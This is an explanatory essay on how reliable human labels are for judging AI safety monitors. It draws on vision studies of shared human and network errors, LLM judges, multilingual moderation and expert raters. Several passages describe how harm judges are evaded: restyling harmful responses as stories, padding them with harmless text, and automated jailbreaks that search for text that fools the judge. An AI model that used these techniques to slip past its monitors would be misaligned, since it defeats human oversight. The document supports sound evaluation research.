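Safety testers seldom have the true answers they would need to measure how much human and machine errors overlap, but vision researchers do. They take a clear photograph of a dog, blur it, reduce its contrast or add noise, and ask people and neural networks what it shows. The people and the networks get the same distorted image, and the researchers know that the right answer is "dog" without asking the people they are testing.

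The reference labels come from other people who saw the original photographs, which are easier to label than the versions shown to the people being scored. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) states the assumption that an answer is wrong if it differs from the label people gave the clean image, as long as the alteration is too small to change what the image really shows.

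### Measuring shared mistakes

Suppose a person and a network each classify 100 images and each get 80 right. They might fail on the same 20 images or on 20 different ones, and their accuracy would be the same either way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to tell these cases apart. It starts from c_obs, the share of images on which the two observers are both right or both wrong. It compares this with c_exp, the share that independent errors would produce, given the observers' accuracies p₁ and p₂:

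c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two observers are each right on 80% of images, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68. If they are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 images, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. They are both right on 70 images and both wrong on 10, and each fails alone on another 10. Independent observers would both fail on only 4. A κ of 1 means two observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 means their failures overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different images.

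Error consistency uses the same kappa formula that testers use for agreement between annotators, but applies it to whether each answer is right or wrong instead of to the labels. In the 10,000-item example, where the labellers and the monitor make independent errors, kappa on their labels is about 0.50 because both tend to label harmful and harmless items correctly, but their error consistency is close to zero. A kappa of 0.50 on the labels therefore doesn't show whether people and a monitor share any mistakes.

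*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more concrete meaning, using a model in which one observer copies the other's successes and failures on some share of the images and performs independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied, so copying on 37.5% of the images would give a κ of 0.375.

When two observers differ in accuracy, κ cannot reach 1. If one is right on 95% of images and the other on 60%, then exactly one of them is right on at least 35% of images. They can be both right or both wrong on at most 65%, so κ cannot exceed 0.15. If one observer never makes a mistake, κ is zero however good or bad the other is. A low κ can therefore mean that two observers fail on different images, or just that one fails much more often.

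### People fail alike, and so do networks

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to an experiment in which ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The images were line drawings, black silhouettes and "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Each person classified 1,280 cue-conflict images and 160 of each of the other two kinds. Sixteen convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, classified the same images after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

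On the cue-conflict images, the average error consistency between two people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, it was only 0.068. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, did no better, at 0.066. Yet the error consistency between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711. On the line drawings, too, the errors of people and networks overlapped little more than expected by chance, while networks' errors overlapped with each other more than people's did, even when the networks had quite different designs. Silhouettes were a partial exception, since the more accurate networks also made more human-like errors on them.

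Some of the gap on cue-conflict images may arise because people and networks apply different definitions of the categories. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that people classify such images almost entirely by shape, whereas networks trained on ImageNet lean towards texture. A network that answers "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin has arguably applied a different definition of the category. But this cannot explain everything, because consistency was also close to zero on line drawings, which have no competing texture.

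Sampling error is another worry. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a larger benchmark from 2021, for which Geirhos and others had tested 52 networks and a group of people on 17 kinds of altered image. They resampled the answers many times to calculate the confidence intervals that the original work had left out. Each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The overall order was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones, but the data could not show which of two networks with similar scores was more human-like. People were still more consistent with each other than any network was with people, and Klein and colleagues conclude that the human–machine gap is "probably real". The size of the gap is less certain, because people's accuracies were closer to each other than to the networks', and the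 ceiling on κ means that this alone would make people look more alike.

For a usable estimate of κ, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%. With 400 items, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the human–machine gap. Safety tests rarely come close to these conditions. If people and a monitor are both right on 98% of 400 items, each makes eight errors. Every error they share raises κ by about 0.13, so whether they seem to fail independently or alike depends on one or two items.

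### From mild distortion to guesswork

A blur setting and a noise setting have no common unit, so it is hard to say whether two distortions are equally severe. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, solved this by measuring each distortion by its effect on people. They used the 2021 benchmark, which supplied 65 conditions, each a single type of distortion at a single strength, with four people per condition. They converted each person's accuracy, a, to log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out scores near 100%. Then they calculated a standard effect size called Glass's delta:

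Δ = (mean log-odds on distorted images − mean log-odds on undistorted images) / standard deviation of the log-odds on undistorted images

On undistorted images, the mean log-odds was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If everyone got half the images right in some condition, the mean log-odds would be 0 and Δ would be −7.6. If everyone performed at the chance level for 16 categories, Δ would be −17.3. Because the formula divides by the spread on undistorted images, a given Δ represents the same change in log-odds for blur as for noise.

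A clustering model sorted the scores into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. People scored above chance in 54 of the 65 conditions. The other 11, which include the heaviest blur, the strongest noise and a contrast of 1%, make up the extreme group. In these conditions people are guessing, so their answers cannot serve as reference labels, and asking more people would not help. If people guess at random among 16 categories, a perfect classifier would match about one in 16 of their answers, and so would a classifier that always answered "boat".

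Below that limit, the way people fail also changes with the severity of the distortion. Xu and colleagues measured error consistency between people and how often two people who both got an image wrong gave the same wrong answer. In the near group, people tended to fail on the same images, and the distortion often suggested the same wrong answer to several of them, which the researchers call a false lead. In the far group, errors became more individual. Low contrast was an exception, because people still agreed closely on which images were hard but gave different wrong answers.

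People make fewer errors on mildly distorted images, but a second or third rater is more likely to repeat those errors. This is a problem for anyone who uses agreement between raters as a sign of quality, because agreement can be high when all the raters have made the same mistake.

The study also compared 31 models with people. They included convolutional networks; vision transformers, a newer design that relates every patch of an image to every other patch; and vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. In the near group, convolutional networks and vision-language models both ranked significantly above vision transformers in error consistency with people. In the far group, vision transformers and vision-language models both ranked above convolutional networks, whose error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. No model was as consistent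 with people as people were with one another. The paper's abstract and introduction give opposite accounts of one of these main findings. The results support the abstract, according to which convolutional networks fail more like people than vision transformers do under mild distortion, and vision transformers fail more like people under heavy distortion. The introduction reverses this.

The design of the networks may not be the cause, since the vision-language models also learned from different data. All the rankings also depend on the same few people in each condition, so testing more models could not remove any peculiarities of those people. Still, the reversal between mild and heavy distortion suggests that the overlap between a monitor's errors and people's, if measured on easy material, may not hold for hard material.

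### How much a majority vote can correct

Teams pool several people's answers because they expect individual mistakes to cancel out. Suppose three raters each answer 80% of yes-or-no items correctly and make independent errors. All three are right on 51.2% of items (0.8³) and exactly two are right on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right on 89.6%. If the three always fail on the same items, the majority is right on 80%, the same as a single rater.

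Real panels fall in between. For a rough estimate, suppose all the raters succeed or fail together on 33.1% of items and are independent on the rest. The error consistency between any two raters is then 0.331, as it was between people on the cue-conflict images.

| Raters who are each 80% accurate | Independent errors | Error consistency 0.331 | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 is right | 89.6% | 86.4% | 80% |
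| Majority of 11 is right | 98.8% | 92.6% | 80% |
| Unanimous verdicts of 3 that are wrong | 1.5% | 10.5% | 20% |

With partly shared errors, no panel, however large, could exceed 93.4% accuracy, because all raters get the same 6.6% of items wrong. Shared errors affect unanimous verdicts most. Some testers keep only the items on which all raters agree, hoping their labels will be correct. With the overlap assumed here, about one in ten of those labels would be wrong, compared with about one in 65 if errors were independent.

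This calculation assumes all items are equally difficult, but on some items most people are wrong, and majority voting makes those labels worse. If each of three raters has a 30% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, their majority is right 21.6% of the time.

When a panel chooses among 16 categories, its most common answer can be right even if most raters are wrong, because their errors may differ. If two raters correctly answer "dog" and the other three answer "bottle", "chair" and "bird", "dog" still wins. This protection is lost when a misleading cue draws raters to the same wrong answer. Panels that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" never have it, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

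Panels of machines have the same problem. Three networks that are each 80% accurate and have an error consistency of 0.711, the figure for ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, would reach only about 83% by majority vote under the same assumptions. Geirhos and colleagues also note that combining networks works less well when they make the same errors. A person and a network with an error consistency of 0.07 would be much better at catching each other's mistakes, provided someone could tell which was right when they disagreed.

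### When the machine sees better than its raters

In 2018, people were clearly better than machines at recognising distorted images. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an experiment from that year that tested three leading networks on 13 kinds of distortion. At a level of noise where people still got 50% to 60% of images right, all three networks were at chance (6.25%). Training a network on one distortion made it better than people at that distortion but helped little with others. By 2021, networks trained on at least 14 million images were nearly as robust as people, and two did better than people overall. But even the best networks were only about half as consistent with people as people were with each other.

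These networks might have improved just because their training images from the web include many blurred and noisy photographs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that are unlikely to appear in training data. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another redraws it in bent vertical lines. A third shifts strips of the image sideways like a faulty video signal. Two cover the object with geometric shapes or with small patches of other photographs, and the last brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid. Nineteen people classified 11,400 images in total under laboratory conditions, with 2.5 seconds to view each image and small bonuses for good results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five strengths of each distortion. EVA-G was the most accurate model overall. GPT-4o is a general-purpose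 model from OpenAI.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| Shifted strips | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 |
| Light and dark grid | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Photo patches | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 |

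On the first three distortions, people and the best models do about equally well. On the other three, EVA-G does far better than even the best person. The size of its lead depends partly on which distortions Li and colleagues chose, and the results don't show that people had got worse since 2018, because the images were different. But people still did worse overall, even with more than ten times as long to look as in the earlier experiments. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones are probably further ahead.

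Human labels would badly understate the accuracy of such a model. On the grid images, EVA-G is right 97.2% of the time and an average person 53.1%. They can agree only when both are right, which happens on at most 53.1% of images, or when both make the same mistake, which happens on at most 2.8%. EVA-G would therefore score at most 56% against that person's labels.

The images still contained enough information to recognise most of the objects. When Li and colleagues gave one network extra training on pictures with these six distortions, its accuracy rose to between 67% and 98%, depending on the distortion. This is also a reason for caution about the extreme group in the study by Xu and colleagues. They infer from people's chance-level answers that those images hold too little information for recognition, but a machine might be able to use information in the images that people cannot.

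A machine may also reach the right answer in a way that people would not accept. At full strength, the photo patches cover more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the best models identify it from the visible background. A model that infers a boat from the water around it will do well on this test but may fail on a boat in a car park. So a model that is more accurate than people on a set of test images is not necessarily more reliable in general.

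The models' errors were still unlike people's. Error consistency between models and people was at most 0.45, and lower for many models. With a gap in overall accuracy as large as that between EVA-G and the average person, it could have reached about 0.60. Error consistency between people could not be measured for comparison, because only one person saw each image.

### Images built to fool a machine

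People regain the advantage on adversarial images. To make one, an attacker calculates which small changes to a picture will push a network towards a wrong answer. Wichmann and Geirhos show a photograph of bananas that ResNet-50 classifies as a crocodile after each pixel is changed by at most 1% of the brightness range. To a person it still looks like bananas. Human labels are an excellent reference for such images because they are correct where the machine fails.

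Images altered to fool networks can sometimes fool people too, especially people who are rushed. Elsayed and colleagues altered images to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that imitates the blur of the human eye. They showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a flickering pattern that cut off further visual processing. Viewers had to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. In one condition, neither choice was correct. The image might show an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and viewers picked "dog" more often than chance.

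When the right answer was available, the alterations also made people choose it less often. To check whether this was only because the picture was worse, Elsayed and colleagues turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the image, which almost eliminated its effect on networks. People made fewer errors with the upside-down pattern than with the original. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment with the same design.

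The effect is weaker but persists when people have more time. In an untimed version with cats and dogs, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% for the altered images and 8.9% for the upside-down control. They concede that these fairly strong alterations may simply have hidden useful details. In three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, they used weaker alterations and no time limit. Viewers saw two versions of the same picture side by side and chose, for example, the one that looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else. They tended to choose the version that networks also rated as more cat-like. The bias was small but appeared for every category tested.

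Wichmann and Geirhos object to describing any of this as human vulnerability to adversarial images. The task in the 2018 experiment was so hard that viewers got only about 75% of unaltered images right, and they were choosing between similar categories. No one has altered a picture of bananas so that a person who looks at it properly sees a crocodile. The objection seems right for labelling. A choice between two nearly identical pictures can reveal a slight bias, but in ordinary labelling the real content of the picture almost always outweighs it. The timed experiment is still relevant to raters who work fast, because it shows that haste can push human errors in the same direction as a machine's. But content moderators spend longer than 63 milliseconds on each image, and the experiments do not show how much of the effect remains at a few seconds.

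Elsayed and colleagues could say that their time-limited viewers were wrong because people with unlimited time still saw the original object. They write that a future experiment to show that people with unlimited time were wrong would need a better source of truth than human labelling. A tester who suspects that careful reviewers have missed something in a transcript has the same problem.

#### Can people guess what the machine saw?

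*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) tested people on images that look like nothing in particular to them but that a network confidently assigns to a category. The researchers asked people to guess the network's answer. Given the network's label and one random alternative, people picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they chose from 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance predicts. When the researchers dropped the instruction to think like a machine and asked only "What is this?", the figure was 90%. They concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines classify images.

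Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. The 88% and 90% are the shares of participants who counted as agreeing with the network more often than chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the network about once, so participants with two or more matches counted, as did half of those with exactly one. By this measure, 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network. On average, people chose the network's label for about 10% of the images, against 2% by chance. None of the 335 participants in the two versions matched it on even half of the images.

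Much of the remaining agreement depended on which alternative labels people were offered. The network classified one image, which contained a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. Next to random labels, "volcano" is a sensible guess. Dujmović and colleagues replaced the random labels with plausible ones, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten images with four labels each, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were plausible, against 25% by chance.

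People do pick up some of the features that networks use, as Zhou and Firestone claim, but far too few for the two to be seeing the same thing. Wichmann and Geirhos are also right that guessing a machine's mistake is different from making it. Anyone designing a labelling task can learn more from how much the answer options affected the results. People who had to choose a label for a meaningless picture gave answers that looked like recognition, and a rater who must mark an unintelligible message "safe" or "unsafe" will also give a label.

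### From pictures to safety labels

The method also works for safety monitoring when testers know the right answers independently of their labellers, for instance because they planted the harm themselves. They can then calculate error consistency between the labellers and the monitor, but should do so separately for harmful and harmless items. Suppose two observers each catch 70% of harmful items and correctly pass 99% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent within each group. On a test set that is half harmful, their overall error consistency is still 0.16, because both make more errors on the harmful items.

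Within each group, error consistency also yields the covariance that testers need in order to allow for dependent errors when they correct a monitor's score:

covariance = κ × [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] / 2

If labellers catch 90% of harmful items and a monitor catches 95%, they would both miss 1 item in 200 if their errors were independent. With an error consistency of 0.33, they would both miss between 5 and 6 in 200.

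Testers can also borrow the idea of ranking conditions by how well people cope with them. Messages in different languages or transcripts of different lengths have no common unit of difficulty either, but testers can plant known harms in each kind and see how many of those harms people find. Accuracy can't show whether people are doing better than chance when harm is rare, because a reviewer who approves everything is then nearly always right. On a yes-or-no label, people are at chance when they are as likely to flag a harmless item as a harmful one, even if they agree closely with each other.

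These figures do not carry over to AI monitors. The error consistency of 0.07 comes from comparing networks trained on labelled photographs with people who had a fifth of a second to look at each image. Many of today's monitors are language models, which learned from human writing and often from human ratings, so they may share more of people's blind spots than those networks did. Only tests on safety tasks can show how many they share. The question of shared mistakes hardly applies to reaction labels.

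Image moderation is the closest match. Someone who labels dark, cluttered or partly covered photographs faces much the same task as the people in the *LAION-C* experiment, and a classifier that disagrees with her may well be right. If they disagree about a clear photograph with an invisible adversarial change, she is probably right. Wichmann and Geirhos note that one could assemble a set of images on which people do well and networks score close to zero, and another on which networks do well and people fail. If a moderation team compares its classifier with its staff on a single mixed sample, the agreement rate will depend on how many images of each kind the sample contains.

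## Unfamiliar text, languages and specialist content

Text usually keeps its information when its form changes, whereas heavy blur can destroy the information in a photograph. A threat in Moroccan Arabic, teenage slang or a simple cipher is still a threat, but only a reader who understands the text can recognize it. Human labels on unfamiliar text can therefore be far better or far worse than a monitor's verdicts, depending on who is reading and how the form has changed.

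### Changes that people read through

Some changes that mislead a monitor barely affect human judgment. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 chatbot responses, half of which a majority of three annotators had called harmful. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story. New human labels matched the original labels for 100% of the lists, 99% of the news reports and 100% of the stories. Four LLM judges, which are language models that rate the output of other models, assessed every version. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses that each judge missed.

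| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The story style made the HarmBench classifier miss 12 more of the 50 harmful responses, an increase of 24 percentage points. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before, but it wrongly flagged three more harmless responses. When the researchers added harmless text around each response in a further test, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the originals, missed all 50 harmful ones.

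Human labels are a sound reference here because the responses remained harmful and people still recognized the harm. But agreement of 99% or more, compared with about 86% among the annotators for *SalamahBench*, suggests that the 100 responses were clear cases. The experiment shows that style alone can mislead a judge about material that people find easy to label, but it provides little evidence about harder material.

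A much larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), looked at harder material. It drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public test set of 400, and sent them to four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some requests were sent plainly and others through four automated attack methods, which alter a request until the model complies. Some of these methods try many variants or use a judge's verdicts to guide the search, so they can find text that fools the judge instead of text that is harmful.

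People then rated 6,642 of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 1 is an explicit refusal, level 3 is partial compliance with caveats, and level 5 is full compliance. The researchers counted levels 3 to 5 as harmful and compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

The judges were scored on 2,746 answers, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's. A different cut-off between "safe" and "harmful" would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the chance that JailJudge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge than those from larger ones.

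Accuracy also varied by topic and by individual request. The judges averaged 57% over all 100 requests according to the paper's text (a figure caption gives 53%) and 70% on the 41 easiest. Part of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same labels to pick the 41 requests and to measure the improvement.

### How good were the audit's own labels?

A judge may perform no better than chance against human labels because the judge is bad or because the labels are. Even a perfect judge would score at chance against random labels, so the audit's conclusions depend on the quality of its labels.

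The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 of 6,642 is 22%. The percentages are swapped rather than the counts, since the paper also reports that the number of answers falls steadily from level 1 to level 5.

The correct figure matters because of how the researchers chose which answers to label. To save effort, they had people label only those that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which creates a form of verification bias. This means that StrongREJECT's precision was about 22%, and that the sample left out most of the plain refusals. Such refusals make up the bulk of all answers, and the other judges would probably have correctly marked them as harmless.

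This selection affects how accurate a judge appears. Suppose a set of 100,000 answers includes the 6,642, and StrongREJECT missed nothing harmful. A judge that is right on 57% of both the harmful and the harmless answers in the labelled sample, and on 99% of everything else, is right on 96% of all answers, but only about 21% of its flags are correct. "Little better than a coin flip" and "96% accurate" can both describe this judge, and neither shows how often its flags are wrong.

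The labels also measure only whether raters thought the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful. Little separates level 2, which counts as harmless and includes answers with "incomplete information", from level 3, which counts as harmful and includes answers with "incomplete instructions". Attacks on small models can also produce gibberish or answers to a different question, and the scale has no obvious place for either.

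As evidence that the labels are consistent, the researchers reviewed 90 assignments themselves. They agreed with the labellers on harmful versus harmless in 95% of them, so they disagreed on four or five. With so few cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 12%. In the worst case, every disagreement would be a harmless answer wrongly labelled harmful, and these errors would make up 55% of the harmful labels. A perfect judge would then score 72% on the balanced set. Label errors on that scale would be a serious flaw, but they could not by themselves lower a perfect judge's score to 57%.

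So the finding still holds that judges raise many false alarms on the output of attacks. A stricter definition of harm would strengthen it, because some answers that now count as harmful would count as harmless. These false alarms can inflate published attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack appears to work. In one comparison, the method that tries the most variants had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

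The evidence also supports the warning against trusting agreement between judges. On some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. One judge was right on 59% of the balanced set but on only 30% of the answers that the other three all got wrong. But the human label is more likely to be mistaken when three judges contradict it, so the true overlap in the judges' errors is probably somewhat smaller.

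The claim that judges are close to random on attacked models does not hold in general, but it does hold for answers that one judge had already flagged, rightly or wrongly. The audit also cannot show how much harm judges miss in total, because people never reviewed the answers that StrongREJECT passed.

### Languages and slang

The raters in both studies could read the text, but *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested people who often could not. The study collected 100 expressions that children and young teenagers use in games and on social media. For instance, "let him cook" can encourage a player who is doing well or mock one who is about to lose. The study tested whether 24 people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models understood the basic meaning, how context changes it and when it could be harmful.

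According to 404 Media's *AI Models and Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'*, moderators scored 72% on basic meaning, 45% on context and 38% on recognising harm. Parents scored 68%, 42% and 35%, and the models did about as well as the parents. A platform that took its gold labels from these moderators would mark a monitor wrong on most of the harmful uses, even if the monitor understood every expression.

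Twelve moderators are a small sample, and models newer than the tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 probably interpret these expressions correctly. But slang keeps changing, so new words will cause the same problem. Young people are the best raters here because their usage determines what the words mean.

When a language has too few raters, developers often label English text and copy the labels to translations. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train and test a monitor for 17 languages. Automated classifiers and language models supplied most of the English labels. To check the result, three proficient speakers of each of the 16 other languages judged 50 items, both in English and in translation.

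The majority's verdict on the translation nearly always matched its verdict on the English original, though people who see both versions of a sentence will tend to judge them alike. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters, was 0.94. The speakers agreed much less with each other about what was harmful, with an alpha of only 0.46, and accurate translation does not fix a label that was already doubtful in English. If translation changed the correct label for 3% of items, a sample of 50 would also have a 22% chance of including none of them.

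Monitors often lose accuracy outside English, some much more than others. Kumar and colleagues report that on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts, MD Judge's F1 score was 85 in English and 39 on the multilingual version. DuoGuard fell from 92 to 50, while Aegis fell only from 84 to 83. The three had similar scores in English, so validating them only in English would not have revealed the large drops.

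An Arabic test can seem to cover dialects without doing so. *SalamahBench* includes each harmful prompt in standard Arabic and five regional varieties. Qwen3Guard matched the human gold labels on 84.7% of the models' responses, Llama Guard 4 on 65.3% and PolyGuard on 59.0%. PolyGuard caught only 6.7% of the unsafe responses, so its score was barely higher than the 57.6% a monitor would get by calling every response safe.

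The models answered almost entirely in standard Arabic, whichever dialect the prompt was in. Only 22 of the 1,440 labelled responses were in a dialect. The gold labels validate monitors on standard Arabic replies, so a platform that moderates posts in Moroccan Arabic can infer little from them.

Human labels help to interpret contradictory results. When the researchers tested the multilingual model Qwen 3.8, Llama Guard 4 flagged unsafe responses to 0.3% of standard Arabic prompts and 3.0% of Moroccan ones, while PolyGuard's rate fell from 1.0% to 0.5%. Without human labels, there would be little reason to prefer either result. The labels show that PolyGuard misses nearly all unsafe responses, so its decrease looks untrustworthy, although Llama Guard 4 also missed most of them in the categories where its sensitivity is reported.

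Raters who don't know a language can work from a machine translation, but then they are judging the translation, not the original text. If the translator misses a coded insult that the monitor also misses, the human label will repeat the monitor's mistake. Harmful items can also drop out of a test if the translation model refuses to translate them. The model that produced the dialect versions of *SalamahBench* at first refused 157 prompts, and the researchers had to retry or use another model to keep nearly all of them.

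### Encoded and very long text

A rater who sees a message that looks like random letters cannot tell whether it is harmful. If she marks it safe, her label means only that she saw nothing harmful, and a monitor that decodes the message and flags it will seem to have raised a false alarm. Showing her the decoded text solves the problem, as long as the decoding is right. The labellers in the *Coin Flip* audit had this kind of help because they saw the original request, not the altered version the attack sent.

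A rater may understand every sentence of a very long text but not have time to read them all. At 250 words a minute, a log of 100,000 words takes almost seven hours. In ten minutes she can read 2.5% of it, so if the log has one harmful passage at a random place and she can't search for it, she will find it about one time in 40. Her "safe" label is then very weak evidence that the log is safe, even though she is qualified to judge the passage. Agent transcripts can have this problem along with others.

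### Chemistry, medicine and other specialist fields

A lay rater can read a specialist text without being able to tell whether it is true or dangerous. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had two OpenAI models answer each one. In each field, ten experts (dietitians or clinical psychologists), ten lay people and GPT-4 chose the better answer.

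| How often they preferred the same answer | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |

A developer would report 80% agreement after validating this judge with lay raters, but 60% or 64% with experts. The gap between 60% and 80% is five of 25 questions, so its size is uncertain. The raters' judgments are also preferences between answers, which depend on clarity and tone as well as safety, and GPT-4 is an old model.

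A psychologist called one answer "Like harmful, bad" because it told someone what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. A dietitian objected that another answer didn't warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and favoured the more detailed answer. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that models agree with lay people because developers train them largely on lay people's ratings. If so, lay labels are a poor check on a monitor in these fields, because the monitor has learned to miss the same problems that lay raters miss.

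Experts can also agree closely with each other while a judge uses the scale quite differently. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 12 commercial models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Three experts scored samples on two 100-point scales, one for how well a model resisted pressure to help and one for how usable its harmful answers were when it complied. The experts' intraclass correlation, which measures how closely numerical ratings agree and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for usability.

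An LLM judge ranked the same samples in a fairly similar order, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, but its scores were on average 23.8 points higher than the experts' for resistance and 18.4 points higher for usability. It therefore rated the models as harder to misuse, and their harmful answers as more dangerous, than the experts did. Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models, but a monitor with a fixed cut-off also needs accurate scores. If it blocks every answer with a usability score above 60, an answer that experts score at 45 would, with the average difference, score about 63 and be blocked.

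Experts can agree closely and still be wrong, particularly about whether a laboratory procedure would work, because reading a procedure doesn't test it. Jin and colleagues cite figures from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that expert validators answered correctly only about 65% of the time. A single expert's verdict would be a bad gold label for questions that hard.

Expert labels can also leave a monitor largely untested if most of them are the same. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two mental health experts and a language model judged whether a chatbot counsellor's responses were harmful. The model agreed with the experts on 78% to 87% of items, which the paper describes as strong alignment, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced 64% to 80% agreement, because most of the responses were harmful. The result is decent evidence that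 the model recognises harmful counselling, but weak evidence that it can avoid flagging good counselling as harmful.

Comparing models with each other cannot replace expert judgment. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), the ratings of large models agreed with each other but not with those of students or experts. Specialist advice seems especially difficult to judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found judges unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and more reliable on overt harms such as violence. *SalamahBench* excludes specialist advice because current monitors could not reliably judge whether a disclaimer made an answer acceptable. The exclusion keeps the benchmark consistent but leaves untested a category where users may be least able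 to notice a mistake.

Some developers hire specialists only where they think it necessary. For Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), specialists from an outside firm labelled material on child sexual abuse, and trained in-house annotators labelled the rest, with three per item. The annotators chose the safer of two responses, and LLM judges matched their choices on 47% to 78% of items, depending on the type of harm. Some of the disagreement arose because only the judges could declare a tie.

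### A test for new kinds of text

Before using human labels for a new kind of text, a tester can ask whether a qualified rater can understand the text well enough to apply the policy in the time allowed. Who is qualified depends on the text. A 12-year-old may be qualified to label gaming slang that a chemist might not understand. A rater who can follow a medical answer but can't tell whether the dose is dangerous doesn't understand it well enough to apply a policy against dangerous medical advice.

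People will label even text they don't understand, so it is better to have them explain what a passage means before asking whether it is harmful. Mehta and Giunchiglia had their young participants explain each expression in their own words instead of choosing from a list. In technical fields, raters can point to the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. A rater who rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason would be scored as correct on a yes-or-no label, but comparing the rater's explanation with the notes reveals the mistake. On some of the tasks, experts did better than the best models tested, though later models may have caught up.

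Testers can also include items whose correct label they already know, to see whether raters do better than chance. They can then give a second group the same items with twice the time, or with a translation or a decoded copy, to find out what the first group lacked. If the second group finds many more of the harmful items, the first group's "safe" labels were largely due to a lack of time or readable text, and they should not count against a monitor that disagreed with them.

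## How the wording of the question changes the label

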